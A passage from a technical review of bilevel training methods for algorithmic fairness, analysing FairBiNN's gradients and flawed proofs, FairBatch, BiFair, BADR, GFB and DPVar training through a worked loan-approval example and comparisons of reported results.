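The follower controls b and can always make φ zero by setting b = a. The leader therefore minimises (a − 2)² + (a − 1)², which gives a = 1.5. Both predictions are then 1.5, the prediction loss is 0.5 and the fairness loss is zero.

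To find this point by gradient descent, the leader has to count the effect of a on f through b as well as the direct effect:

df/da = ∂f/∂a + (∂f/∂b) · (db\*/da)

The last factor is the gradient of the inner solution. Because ∂φ/∂b stays at zero as the follower responds, it equals

db\*/da = −(∂²φ/∂a∂b) / (∂²φ/∂b²)

In the example, this is 1 because the follower matches every change in a. At a = b = 2, the direct effect is zero because A's prediction is exactly right. But the effect through b is 2, so the leader should lower a, which makes A's prediction slightly worse and B's much better.

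In a neural network, the second derivatives form a huge matrix, so developers approximate this term. They can unroll the inner problem, which means running a few gradient steps for the follower and differentiating through them. With a step size of 0.1 in the example, one step captures 20% of the follower's response and ten steps capture 89%. They can also keep a running estimate of the missing term, as Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) do in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

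The result depends on which objective is in the outer problem. If the outer problem optimized fairness over a and the inner problem optimized accuracy over b, both predictions would be 1 and the prediction loss would double to 1. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) puts the fairness metric in the outer problem, but its inner problem balances the groups' losses.

### How FairBiNN divides a network

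The best-known method with separate parameters is FairBiNN, which Yazdani-Jahromi, Yalabadi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)*. It assigns whole layers of a neural network to either accuracy or fairness. In the model for the Adult data, the input features pass through two accuracy layers, then one fairness layer, then a final accuracy layer that produces the score.

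The accuracy layers minimise the ordinary prediction loss. The fairness layer minimises the absolute difference between the two groups' mean scores, which is 0.17 for the bank's baseline model. A known weakness of this surrogate is that equal mean scores don't guarantee equal approval rates.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Draw a batch, calculate the prediction loss, and update the accuracy layers while the fairness layer stays fixed.
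2. Draw another batch, calculate the difference in mean scores, and update the fairness layer while the accuracy layers stay fixed.

Each step has its own learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. For the Adult data, the rate was 0.001 for the accuracy layers and 0.00001 for the fairness layer.

The next table compares these updates with the gradients of a summed loss and of an exact bilevel method.

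| Method | Gradient for accuracy parameters | Gradient for fairness parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | ∂f/∂a + λ · ∂φ/∂a | ∂f/∂b + λ · ∂φ/∂b |
| FairBiNN | ∂f/∂a | ∂φ/∂b |
| Exact bilevel | ∂f/∂a + (∂f/∂b) · (db\*/da) | ∂φ/∂b |

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues consider it an advantage that no fairness term interferes with the accuracy layers. But the separation also means that the fairness layer's gradient does nothing to preserve information about who will repay. If two changes to that layer narrow the gap equally, its gradient does not favor the one that harms prediction less.

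### Where the alternating steps lead

The paper describes unrolling the follower's steps and differentiating through them, but its printed algorithm takes plain gradient steps and omits the term for the follower's response. The reported running times fit the printed algorithm. An epoch (one pass through the data) took 0.62 seconds on Adult, compared with 0.60 for a summed loss, and differentiating through extra steps would normally take noticeably longer.

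Plain alternating steps can converge only to a point where ∂f/∂a and ∂φ/∂b are both zero. At best, this point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither the leader nor the follower can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. In a neural network, zero gradients imply only that tiny changes would not help, and the steps may also cycle without converging. In the bank's two-number example, the leader sets a = 2 regardless of b, and the follower then moves b to 2.

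| Method | a | b | Prediction loss | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summed loss, λ = 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Exact bilevel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain alternating steps | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The alternating steps end with the same fairness loss as the exact bilevel solution but twice its prediction loss. Minimizing a summed loss gets much closer to the exact solution. At λ = 100, it gives a prediction loss of 0.495 and a fairness loss of almost zero.

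The fairness learning rate affects how fast training moves, but not the points where it can settle. Starting from the predictions 2 and 1, 100 fairness steps at a rate of 0.001 bring b to 1.18 and the fairness loss to 0.67, while 100 steps at a rate of 0.01 bring them to 1.87 and 0.02. Both runs would eventually reach b = 2. Throughout, the prediction loss is twice the lowest possible for that level of fairness, because only B's prediction has moved.

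The intermediate trade-offs that Yazdani-Jahromi's group report for FairBiNN probably depend largely on how long training runs and how large the steps are. If the fairness layer gives the same output for everyone, and no connection bypasses it, all scores are equal and the fairness loss is zero. An exact solution to the bilevel problem would therefore always close the gap in mean scores on the training data, so training must have stopped short of that solution in the intermediate cases. A developer who changes the number of epochs will probably need to retune the fairness rate.

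The paper's settings also list a number called η, separate from the fairness learning rate. Sakata and Fukuchi describe it as a multiplier on the fairness loss. FairBiNN uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the loss by a constant should barely change the steps. But η has a large effect in the experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why, so anyone reproducing the method needs to check how the code uses it.

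### Problems with the proofs

FairBiNN's theory is supposed to show that the method reaches Pareto-optimal models, where neither the prediction loss nor the fairness loss can fall without the other rising, and that its prediction loss is no higher than it would be from training on the sum of the two losses. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues stated on the NeurIPS conference checklist that their proofs were complete and correct, but the printed proofs don't support that claim.

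According to Theorem 3.6, a change in the parameters that doesn't raise the fairness loss doesn't raise the prediction loss either, so there would be no trade-off. But in the two-number example, moving b from 1 to 1.1 lowers the fairness loss from 1 to 0.81 and raises the prediction loss from 0 to 0.01. The step is small and the prediction loss is strictly convex, as the theorem requires.

The proof bounds the rise in prediction loss by a constant times the size of the step, then treats the rise as negligible because the step is small. But small rises add up, and ten rises of 0.1 take the prediction loss from 0 to 1. The proof also assumes, without justification, that a lower fairness loss means the accuracy parameters have moved closer to their best values. The paper's experiments contradict the theorem, because raising η lowers both disparity and accuracy.

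Theorem 3.7 states that one sufficiently small gradient step takes the fairness parameters to the unique minimum of the fairness loss. Starting from a = 2 and b = 1, a step of size 0.1 moves b to 1.2 and lowers the fairness loss from 1 to 0.64, but the minimum is zero, at b = 2. The proof correctly shows that a small step lowers the loss, but then treats the resulting point as the minimum.

Theorem 3.8 uses these two results to apply a 1995 result by Migdalas on when a Stackelberg equilibrium is Pareto optimal. Without these two results, the paper hasn't shown that FairBiNN meets Migdalas's conditions.

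The exact equilibrium is Pareto optimal, however, if the follower can always bring the fairness loss to zero and the leader can choose among the follower's equally good solutions. It then has the lowest prediction loss of any model with zero fairness loss. This result applies to the exact solution at 1.5 but not to the alternating steps, which end at 2 with a higher prediction loss and no improvement in fairness.

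Theorem 3.9 compares FairBiNN with a summed loss. Write f₁ and φ₁ for the losses of the FairBiNN solution, and f₂ and φ₂ for those of the summed-loss solution. The proof argues that

f₁ = (f₁ + λφ₁) − λφ₁ ≤ (f₁ + λφ₁) − λφ₂ ≤ (f₂ + λφ₂) − λφ₂ = f₂

The first inequality requires φ₂ to be no larger than φ₁. The proof's reason is that the summed-loss solution minimises φ, but it actually minimises f + λφ. The second inequality, step 16 in the paper, requires f₁ + λφ₁ to be no larger than f₂ + λφ₂. The reason given is that the summed-loss solution minimises the sum, which implies the opposite:

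f₂ + λφ₂ ≤ f₁ + λφ₁

Rearranging this gives

φ₁ − φ₂ ≥ (f₂ − f₁) / λ

If FairBiNN has a lower prediction loss than the global minimiser of the summed loss, it must have a higher fairness loss, by at least the difference in prediction loss divided by λ. In the example with λ = 1, the summed-loss solution has a prediction loss of 0.22 and a fairness loss of 0.11, so any solution with a prediction loss of 0.12 must have a fairness loss of at least 0.21.

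The theorem also sets λ equal to the fairness learning rate, although λ affects where training ends and the learning rate affects how fast it gets there. In the theorem's formal statement, the bilevel approach only "may be better" under certain conditions, which is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

FairBiNN could still do better in practice, because neural network training rarely finds a global minimum and the inequality applies to losses on the training data, not accuracy on new data. Experiments are needed to determine whether separate parameters help.

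### Results on tabular data

The main experiments use the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and Heritage Health, a dataset of about 51,000 patients. The Heritage Health task is to predict an index of ten-year mortality, with nine age groups as the sensitive attribute.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues compared FairBiNN directly with a summed loss, using the same architecture and optimiser settings for both. On Adult, the prediction loss after 200 epochs was about 0.23 for FairBiNN and 0.26 for the summed loss. This difference alone is weak evidence for FairBiNN, since a less fair model can easily have a lower prediction loss. They also varied η and λ and plotted accuracy against disparity. FairBiNN was more accurate at every level of disparity on both datasets, and its advantage was larger on Heritage Health, where the summed loss gave erratic results.

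Those curves are the best evidence for choosing FairBiNN over a penalty, but they come from only two datasets and have no error bars. The erratic results may also mean that the summed loss needed different settings. A developer choosing between the methods should tune each separately and compare them at the same measured disparity.

The wider comparison covered seven other methods, including adversarial training and methods that learn representations with less information about the group. FairBiNN did clearly better than these on Adult and was close to the best on Heritage Health. Yazdani-Jahromi's group trained with five random seeds and plotted the average accuracy against the largest disparity, so a point on the graph doesn't describe any single model. Using the largest disparity is cautious, but they plotted Pareto solutions from the course of training, which leaves out the worse models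 that a developer might also get.

The appendix reports that η = 1,000 gave 82.9% accuracy and a gap of 1.2 percentage points on Adult. On Heritage Health, η = 700 gave 80.2% accuracy, but the gap was still 23 points. The appendix calls this a reasonable trade-off, though it is far from demographic parity.

With the total number of parameters held constant, placing the fairness layer at the last hidden layer gave the highest accuracy and the smallest disparity on both datasets. The paper suggests that this is because the features are richest there and the layer affects the output more directly. One fairness layer gave the best overall trade-off on Adult, while three did on Heritage Health, so the number of fairness layers also needs tuning.

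### Results on graphs and photographs

The graph experiments use two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and a set of about 400 NBA basketball players linked through Twitter. The Pokec task is to predict a user's field of work. The NBA task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median, with American and international players as the groups. The table compares FairBiNN with FairGAT, another fairness method for graph networks, using averages over five runs.

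| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | FairGAT | 70.1% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Pokec-z | FairBiNN | 71.0% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Pokec-n | FairGAT | 70.0% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Pokec-n | FairBiNN | 70.1% | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |
| NBA | FairGAT | 71.5% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| NBA | FairBiNN | 77.1% | 0.3 points | 12.8 points |

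On the NBA data, FairBiNN was 5.6 points more accurate and almost reached demographic parity, but its equal-opportunity gap, the difference in true-positive rates between the groups, was 12.8 points. None of the eight competing methods had a gap above 5 points. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues note that the two fairness measures can diverge because training targets only demographic parity. They describe the NBA result as effective mitigation of discrimination, but this is true only for demographic parity.

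The experiments on photographs used CelebA to predict whether a person was labelled attractive, smiling or wavy-haired, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared FairBiNN with ordinary training, a direct penalty on the gap, adversarial training and Fair Mixup, a data-augmentation method. The paper reports that FairBiNN balanced precision and fairness better overall, with competitive results for wavy hair.

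The type of fairness layer changed the balance on CelebA. Average precision summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Fairness layer | Average precision | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.646 | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Convolutional | 0.617 | 5.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Residual block | 0.568 | 4.0 points | 12.6 points |

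They attribute the residual block's smaller demographic-parity gap to its role in forming image features and to its skip connections, which carry information past some of the processing. But every reduction in that gap came with lower precision and a larger equal-opportunity gap. The results for different layers may represent different points on the trade-off, so the table doesn't show that one type is better.

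Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on demographic parity, gives no absolute guarantee of fairness, and was not tested with data augmentation. They also say that the theory excludes attention mechanisms and softmax, the function that usually turns a network's outputs into probabilities for several classes. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and they believe neither attention nor softmax meets this condition. They are mistaken about softmax. With two classes, it is the sigmoid function of the difference between the inputs, and their own appendix proves that the sigmoid is Lipschitz continuous. They are right about standard attention, but their graph experiments used an attention network, so the theory as stated does not cover those results.

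### A test by other researchers

In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi published a comparison with FairBiNN as a baseline. They trained it at ten settings of η, with five runs each, on CelebA, Adult, COMPAS and UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs. Their main score, hypervolume, is the area between a method's best trade-off points and a fixed point with low accuracy and high disparity, so a larger value is better.

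| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBiNN | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| EPO (multi-objective training) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| FairBayes (post-processing) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| YOTO (one network for many penalty weights) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

On UTKFace and COMPAS, FairBiNN scored highest of the methods tested. On CelebA and Adult, it did worse than FairBayes, which trains an ordinary model and then sets a threshold for each group. The difference between these two methods was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on UTKFace.

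Hypervolume depends only on a method's best points, so Sakata and Fukuchi also measured how far the worse points fell from the ideal. FairBiNN did worse than FairBayes by this measure on all four datasets. It sometimes found very good trade-offs, but some settings of η gave poor ones. A developer would need to train several models and use validation data to discard the bad ones.

Sakata and Fukuchi ran a new test of the method rather than replicating the 2024 results, using different tabular features and a different prediction loss. For photographs, they made the last group of residual blocks the fairness component, although the original CelebA experiments used a fully connected layer and the ablation found lower precision with a residual block. This may partly explain FairBiNN's low score on CelebA. They also didn't train an ordinary penalised model at each weight. YOTO is the closest substitute,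 but it uses one network for every weight and may need a wider one to do that well, so YOTO's low scores don't show whether FairBiNN beats a penalty.

Testing several fairness levels takes less time with post-processing than with bilevel training. Training one FairBiNN model on CelebA took about 37 minutes, so ten settings took more than six hours. FairBayes, a post-processing method, took about 30 minutes to train once, and changing its fairness level afterwards took a fraction of a second.

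## Bilevel training that learns group weights or representations

In FairBiNN, some of the network's own layers minimise the disparity. Other bilevel methods train the predictor on an ordinary prediction loss in the inner problem and use the outer problem to change what the predictor learns from. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) changes how often each group's records appear in training. BiFair, introduced in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer, 2021), gives every record its own weight. Of two methods from 2026, BADR adjusts one weight per group, and Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) adjusts the features that reach the final layers. DPVar training, also from 2026, instead puts the predictor in the outer problem and estimates the disparity in the inner one.

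| Method | Inner problem minimises | Outer problem minimises | Outer problem adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch | Prediction loss on resampled records | Largest gap in error rates | Sampling rates by group and label |
| BiFair | Prediction loss on weighted records | Fairness loss on records with a known group | One weight per record |
| BADR | Weighted sum of the groups' losses | A chosen fairness metric | One weight per group |
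| GFB | Prediction loss of the final layers | Prediction loss plus distance from the parity threshold | The earlier layers |
| DPVar training | Error in estimating the average prediction at each attribute value | Prediction loss plus the variance of those averages | The predictor |

### Sampling rates and record weights

FairBatch starts with ordinary mini-batches. After each pass through the data, it compares the groups' error rates and draws more records from the group with the higher rate. For equal opportunity, it compares only people who repaid. If the bank's past records resemble its 1,000 applicants, 33% are repaid loans in A, 24.5% are repaid loans in B and 42.5% are defaults. FairBatch would shift a share δ of the sampling from A's repaid loans to B's and keep the share of defaults the same.

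The effect is easy to calculate for a flexible model that knows each applicant's group. If B's repaid loans appear u times as often as they should, the fitted score in B is uη/(uη + 1 − η), where η is the true chance of repaying. This passes 0.5 when η exceeds 1/(1 + u). Substituting the sampling shares gives these thresholds:

- group A: 1/(2 − δ/0.33)
- group B: 1/(2 + δ/0.245)

These are the optimal thresholds for equal opportunity, with δ in place of λ. So in this ideal case, resampling by group and label loses no more accuracy than equal opportunity requires.

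Each update raises δ by a fixed step if group B has the higher error rate and lowers it otherwise. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the formula is right. Roh and colleagues prove that every update brings the sampling rate one step closer to the best value, until it is within a step of it. The proof covers a single disparity and assumes well-behaved losses and an exact solution to the inner problem before each update. The bank's applicants have blocks of identical scores, so δ would end up moving back and forth across 0.11, and the gap would alternate between 15 points in A's favour and 3 points in B's.

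Equalized odds and demographic parity require two sampling rates, and at each update FairBatch adjusts only the rate tied to the larger disparity. With many groups, it saves time by comparing each group only with the next one on a list. If each of those gaps is at most 2 points, the first and last of nine groups could still differ by 16 points. In tests on COMPAS, Adult and UTKFace, Roh and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods. Changing one line of code can be enough to add FairBatch to an existing training program.

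FairBatch needs the sensitive attribute for every training record, whereas BiFair needs it for only a few. In the inner problem, BiFair trains the model on all the records, each with its own weight. In the outer problem, it measures the difference in average loss between groups on the few records that include the attribute, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that difference. To calculate the adjustment, BiFair takes two training steps and differentiates through them.

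Ozdayi and colleagues compared BiFair with a simpler approach that predicts the missing attributes from the known ones and then applies an existing fairness method. They used logistic regression on the Adult data and measured the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Method | Gap, all attributes known | Gap, 0.1% known |
|---|---|---|
| BiFair | 5.8 points | 7.8 points |
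| Reweighting, with predicted attributes | 6.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Mutual-information penalty, with predicted attributes | 8.2 points | 10.8 points |

Ordinary training left a gap of 15.6 points, and a method that uses no attributes left 14.6. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was between 81% and 82% for every method. The result at 0.1% is surprisingly good for a sample of only about 20 people. About a third of the people in the Adult data are women, and roughly one in nine of those women earned over $50,000, so a random sample of 20 would contain fewer than one such woman on average. So few labels may not give the same result elsewhere. On the Bank Marketing data, BiFair did better than the simpler approach on two fairness measures at 0.1% but worse on equal opportunity.

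### One weight per group

BADR stands for Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarization. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* introduced it in January 2026 to reduce a disparity without making predictions needlessly worse for any group. It starts from the average prediction loss in each group, F_A and F_B, which are 0.557 and 0.617 for the bank's baseline model. The two levels are

- outer: minimise Fair(w\*(λ)) over the group weights λ
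- inner: w\*(λ) minimises λ_A · F_A(w) + λ_B · F_B(w)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Fair can be any differentiable measure of disparity. The accompanying software includes seven such measures, with smooth surrogates for approval rates and true-positive rates.

A model is on the group-loss front if no other model has a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. The inner problem minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses. When it has a unique solution, that solution is on the front, because a model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a weighted sum at least as low, which uniqueness rules out. Ordinary training weights groups by their size, so it ends on the front too.

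A model with one adjustable number shows how this works. Suppose a bank predicts what people can repay each month as w times their income. In convenient units, people in A have an income of 2 and can repay 2, while people in B have an income of 1 and can repay 0.5. The group losses are

- F_A = (2w − 2)²
- F_B = (w − 0.5)²

The best w is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the front is every value in between.

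| Training | w | Loss, A | Loss, B | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Minimax (lowest worst-group loss) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| BADR, minimising the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal weights plus a strong penalty | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

BADR puts all the weight on B, which halves the gap compared with training for A alone. It can't reduce the gap further, because that requires a w below 0.5, where predictions get worse for both groups. A penalty on the squared gap can. With equal group weights and a penalty weight p, training gives w = 4.5/(5 + 2p), so the model leaves the front when p exceeds 2. The last row of the table uses p = 6.5.

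*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* shows the same thing on real data. It trains logistic regression on three samples from ACSEmployment, the census task of predicting who has a job, with men and women as the groups. The penalty is on individual unfairness, the average squared difference between predictions for people in different groups, with more weight on pairs with the same outcome. As the penalty changes, the models trace a path that departs significantly from the group-loss front in all three samples. The strength of the penalties is unclear because the paper calls ν the penalty weight and varies it from 0.000001 to about 0.3, but its formula divides the penalty by ν, which would make the weights run from about 3 to 1,000,000.

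### Two different fronts

The penalised models that the paper calls inefficient are inefficient only when judged by the groups' prediction losses. The group-loss front shows the trade-off between those losses and leaves out disparity. In the one-number example, the penalised model's gap is half the smallest gap on that front, and no model with a gap that small has a lower total loss. The penalised model is therefore on the trade-off curve between prediction and disparity.

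The original loan example shows how much the front and the trade-off curve can differ. The bank's scores are exactly right in both groups, so neither group's loss can go any lower, and the front is a single point, the baseline model. A flexible model trained with BADR would give the same scores under any group weights, leaving the same 40-point gap in approvals. The trade-off curve continues from the baseline model to demographic parity, where accuracy is 3 points lower.

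Leaving the front doesn't necessarily make anyone in B worse off. When the bank approves B's applicants at a cutoff of 0.45, it makes more wrong predictions about B, but 100 more people in B get loans. Levelling down concerns the decisions people receive, so this isn't a case of it.

According to *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, methods such as FairBatch may produce a model that is not on the Pareto front, because their weights depend on the label as well as the group. The same dependence on the label lets FairBatch narrow the bank's gap, which BADR can't do. BADR suits a developer whose model is too simple to fit every group well, who has to decide which group's predictions to favour, and who can accept a remaining disparity. A developer who has to meet a fixed limit on disparity should check whether any model on the front meets it.

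### How BADR learns the weights

An obvious way to solve the outer problem is to retrain the model after every change in the weights. BADR-GD, the paper's main algorithm, avoids this by taking one small step on each of three quantities in every round:

1. Move the model down the gradient of the weighted group losses.
2. Update an auxiliary vector v, which estimates −H⁻¹∇Fair. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss.
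3. Change each group's weight by −γ(∇F_a · v), where γ is a step size, then adjust the weights so that they are non-negative and add up to 1.

The product ∇F_a · v estimates how much the disparity would change if group a's weight rose slightly. In the one-number example, with equal weights and the squared gap w² as the metric, H is 5 and ∇Fair is 1.8, so v converges to −0.36. The loss gradients are −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. The products are therefore 0.288 for A and −0.288 for B, so the algorithm shifts weight from A to B.

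Under the convergence theorem, the average over T rounds of the squared outer gradient plus a multiple of the model's squared distance from the inner solution shrinks in proportion to 1/T. So the algorithm approaches a point where small changes in the weights don't help. This may not be the fairest point on the front, because the paper's plots show that the disparity can have several local minima as the weights change. The theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks but allows logistic regression with a standard regularisation term.

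BADR-SGD, the version for mini-batches, also caps the size of each change to the weights. More rounds can't remove the sampling-noise term in its error bound, so the developer also needs larger batches. By the paper's estimate, halving the remaining gradient takes 16 times as much computation.

### Comparisons along the group-loss front

The experiments compare BADR with four other ways of weighting groups. These include minimax training, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group, balanced weighting, which gives smaller groups more weight, and one-group fitting, which trains on each group separately and keeps the fairest model. The classification results are averages over 102 state-level census datasets, and the regression results are averages over four datasets with ten random splits each. The groups are men and women in every dataset.

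| Weighting | Accuracy | Individual unfairness | Regression error | Demographic-parity disparity in regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Equal | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| Balanced | 76.3% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| One group | 75.9% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.02 |

BADR had the lowest disparity on both tasks and lost almost no accuracy in classification. Its disparity was 13% lower than that of minimax training in classification and 19% lower in regression. Balanced weighting, a common remedy, made little difference compared with equal weights.

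Still, most of the disparity remained. The comparison includes no penalised or constrained model, so it doesn't show whether BADR gives a better trade-off than a penalty. The standard deviations are also large, partly because the datasets differ so much, and the paper doesn't report how often BADR did better on the same dataset.

A larger test on ACSEmployment covered six fairness metrics and many ways of dividing people into groups. Minimax training came close to BADR on the training data, but on new data it more often did poorly on demographic parity, equal opportunity and the variance of group losses.

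Convex group losses don't quite guarantee that minimax training ends on the group-loss front, although the paper states that they do. For the bank, training lowers B's loss to 0.617. Lowering A's loss below 0.617 would not improve the minimax objective, so training can leave it there even though 0.557 is possible. The regularisation term in the experiments avoids this problem by making the solution unique.

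### Representations that allow later changes

With BADR, as with a penalty, a developer has to retrain the model to get a different level of disparity. Sakata and Fukuchi designed GFB to avoid this retraining. GFB trains a neural network's representation, the intermediate features that its final layers turn into a score, so that the bank can later move the groups' thresholds with less loss of accuracy.

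Sakata and Fukuchi's method is based on a formula for the accuracy that a bank regains by relaxing parity. Each decision that changes back regains an expected |2η − 1| correct decisions, where η is the applicant's probability of repaying. If the parity thresholds are 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B, the bank would regain more per decision from applicants just below 0.65 in A or just above 0.35 in B than from those near 0.5. The method therefore trains the representation to bring scores closer to the parity thresholds.

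The inner problem fits the final layers to minimise the prediction loss. The outer problem adjusts the earlier layers to minimise a weighted sum of that loss and a distance loss. The distance loss includes only people who fall between the ordinary threshold and their group's parity threshold, and measures how far their log-odds are from the parity threshold.

The parity thresholds move whenever the scores change, so the outer gradient has to include their movement. Sakata and Fukuchi replace the approval gap with a smooth surrogate φ(Z, t), where Z stands for the scores and t sets both thresholds. Since t has to keep φ at zero, its gradient is

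∂t/∂Z = −(∂φ/∂Z) / (∂φ/∂t)

The rest of the method, called MA-SOBA, resembles BADR-GD. It updates the final layers, the earlier layers and an auxiliary vector together, and smooths the outer gradient with a running average.

This approach can't raise the best possible trade-off curve, because a representation contains no information that was not in the original features. If an ordinary model's probabilities are exact, using a separate threshold for each group is already optimal for demographic parity. GFB can only help when ordinary training has learned the probabilities imperfectly, so experiments are needed to show whether it does.

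The table adds GFB to the earlier hypervolume comparison of FairBiNN with FairBayes (post-processing) and other methods, where larger is better.

| Dataset | GFB | Best retrained method | FairBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.82 | 0.77 (EPO) | 0.73 |
| UTKFace | 0.86 | 0.89 (FairBiNN) | 0.82 |
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.76 (FairBiNN) | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.84 (FairBiNN) | 0.76 |

GFB matched or came close to models retrained for every fairness level. It also had the fewest poor trade-offs of any method on all four datasets. Its advantage over FairBayes was clear on CelebA but less certain elsewhere. On COMPAS, the median improvement across five runs was only 0.002, so a few runs account for most of the average gain. The comparison with EPO may also favour GFB, because Sakata and Fukuchi selected GFB models by hypervolume on validation data and EPO models by weighted loss.

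GFB needs each person's group at prediction time. It also handles only two groups and two classes, and doesn't support equalized odds.

### Attributes without groups

All of these methods divide people into groups, but age, for example, is a continuous attribute, and few people may share any exact value. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, handle such attributes by measuring how the average prediction varies with the attribute. For a predictor f, features X, outcome Y and attribute A, they minimise

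E[(f(X) − Y)²] + α · Var(E[f(X) | A])

The variance is called DPVar, and α is a penalty weight. If the average predicted repayment is 1.2 at age 25, 1.8 at 45 and 1.2 at 65, with the same number of people at each age, DPVar is 0.08. A covariance penalty would be zero, because the predictions rise and then fall by the same amount. With two groups, DPVar is a constant times the squared difference between the groups' mean predictions, so it can also miss a gap in approval rates.

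The average prediction at each attribute value is unknown and changes as the predictor is trained. The inner problem estimates it by regression, finding the function h that minimises E[(f(X) − h(A))²], usually with a second neural network. This problem is called functional because its solution is a function.

For this squared error, the effect of the inner solution on the outer gradient has a simple formula. The penalty pushes person i's prediction down in proportion to

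2α · (h(aᵢ) − μ)

where μ is the overall average prediction. Someone whose age group gets above-average predictions therefore gets a lower one, and vice versa. The method based on this formula, FBO, needs no matrix of second derivatives. An alternative, ITD, differentiates through several steps of the inner regression. Both use one half of the training data to fit h and the other half to measure prediction error, so the predictor learns from fewer outcomes than it would with an ordinary penalty.

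Petrulionyte and colleagues tested both methods on 21 public regression tasks, treating some ordinary features as sensitive. They set three limits on DPVar and counted how often each method had the lowest error among those that met the limit on validation data. ITD did so most often at all three limits, and FBO came second at the strictest and loosest.

They also predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with ten measures of ethnicity, age, immigration and English proficiency as the attribute. In this test, the only one on real demographic data, the bilevel methods FBO and ITD had some of the best trade-offs. They had no clear advantage over an older, simpler penalty on linear dependence, which was also among the best and has a closed-form solution. They did have a clear advantage over an earlier method that estimates averages on a grid. That method had to be reduced to two dimensions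 for the comparison, because a grid for all ten attributes would need 3.57 trillion points.

### Computing cost compared with a grid of penalties

Searching a grid of ten penalty weights takes ten training runs. Whether a bilevel method takes less compute depends on how much longer each bilevel run takes and how many fairness levels the developer gets from it.

| Method | Extra work in each run | Result of one run |
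|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Calculating the penalty | One model for one penalty weight |
| FairBatch | Measuring group losses after each pass | One model aimed at parity |
| BiFair | Three passes per update of the record weights, by its developers' settings | One model aimed at parity |
| BADR | Gradients for every group, plus an auxiliary vector | One model on the group-loss front |
| GFB | 1.2 to 1.7 times FairBayes's training time | A model with adjustable fairness |
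| DPVar training | Refitting a regression before each update | One model for one penalty weight |

FairBatch can therefore need much less computation than a grid for a developer who wants parity, but it doesn't trace the trade-off curve. BiFair also has to keep its inner steps in memory until it has updated the weights, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. A version of BADR that fully solves the inner problem at each round ran out of memory at 25,000 records on a laptop with 32 GB, but BADR-SGD works in batches and can handle more records.

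GFB saves the most time when a developer needs several levels of disparity. On CelebA, training took about 50 minutes, and finding thresholds for ten levels then took 0.05 seconds. Sakata and Fukuchi didn't time a penalty grid, but ordinary training took about 30 minutes, so ten penalised models would take around five hours. GFB would be faster for two or more levels. On Adult, it would save only about ten minutes. These times exclude tuning, and GFB has several step sizes and a loss weight to set.

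DPVar training still needs a grid search because α is a penalty weight. Petrulionyte and colleagues allowed each gradient-trained method up to 90 configurations per dataset, with as many as 12 penalty weights.

For two groups that the bank can identify at prediction time, FairBayes is still the fastest option. A developer can train it first and use its curve on validation data to decide whether a bilevel method is worth the extra time.

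## What studies report about the loss of accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy lost to a fairness method by subtracting the fairer model's accuracy from the baseline model's. Recent results range from no loss to a loss of about 15 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from real differences between populations, and some from how the researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

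The baseline model needs as much tuning as the fairer one. For the bank, the best possible accuracy is 70.5% without a fairness requirement and 67.5% with demographic parity. If a researcher tuned the baseline badly and it reached only 66%, parity would appear to raise accuracy by 1.5 points.

Two fairness methods can be compared only at the same level of disparity. A rule with 69.5% accuracy and a 20-point gap is neither better nor worse than one with 67.5% accuracy and no gap, since both are on the bank's trade-off curve. Comparing whole curves lets researchers match the methods at each level of disparity and stops them from reporting only the penalty weight that happened to work best.

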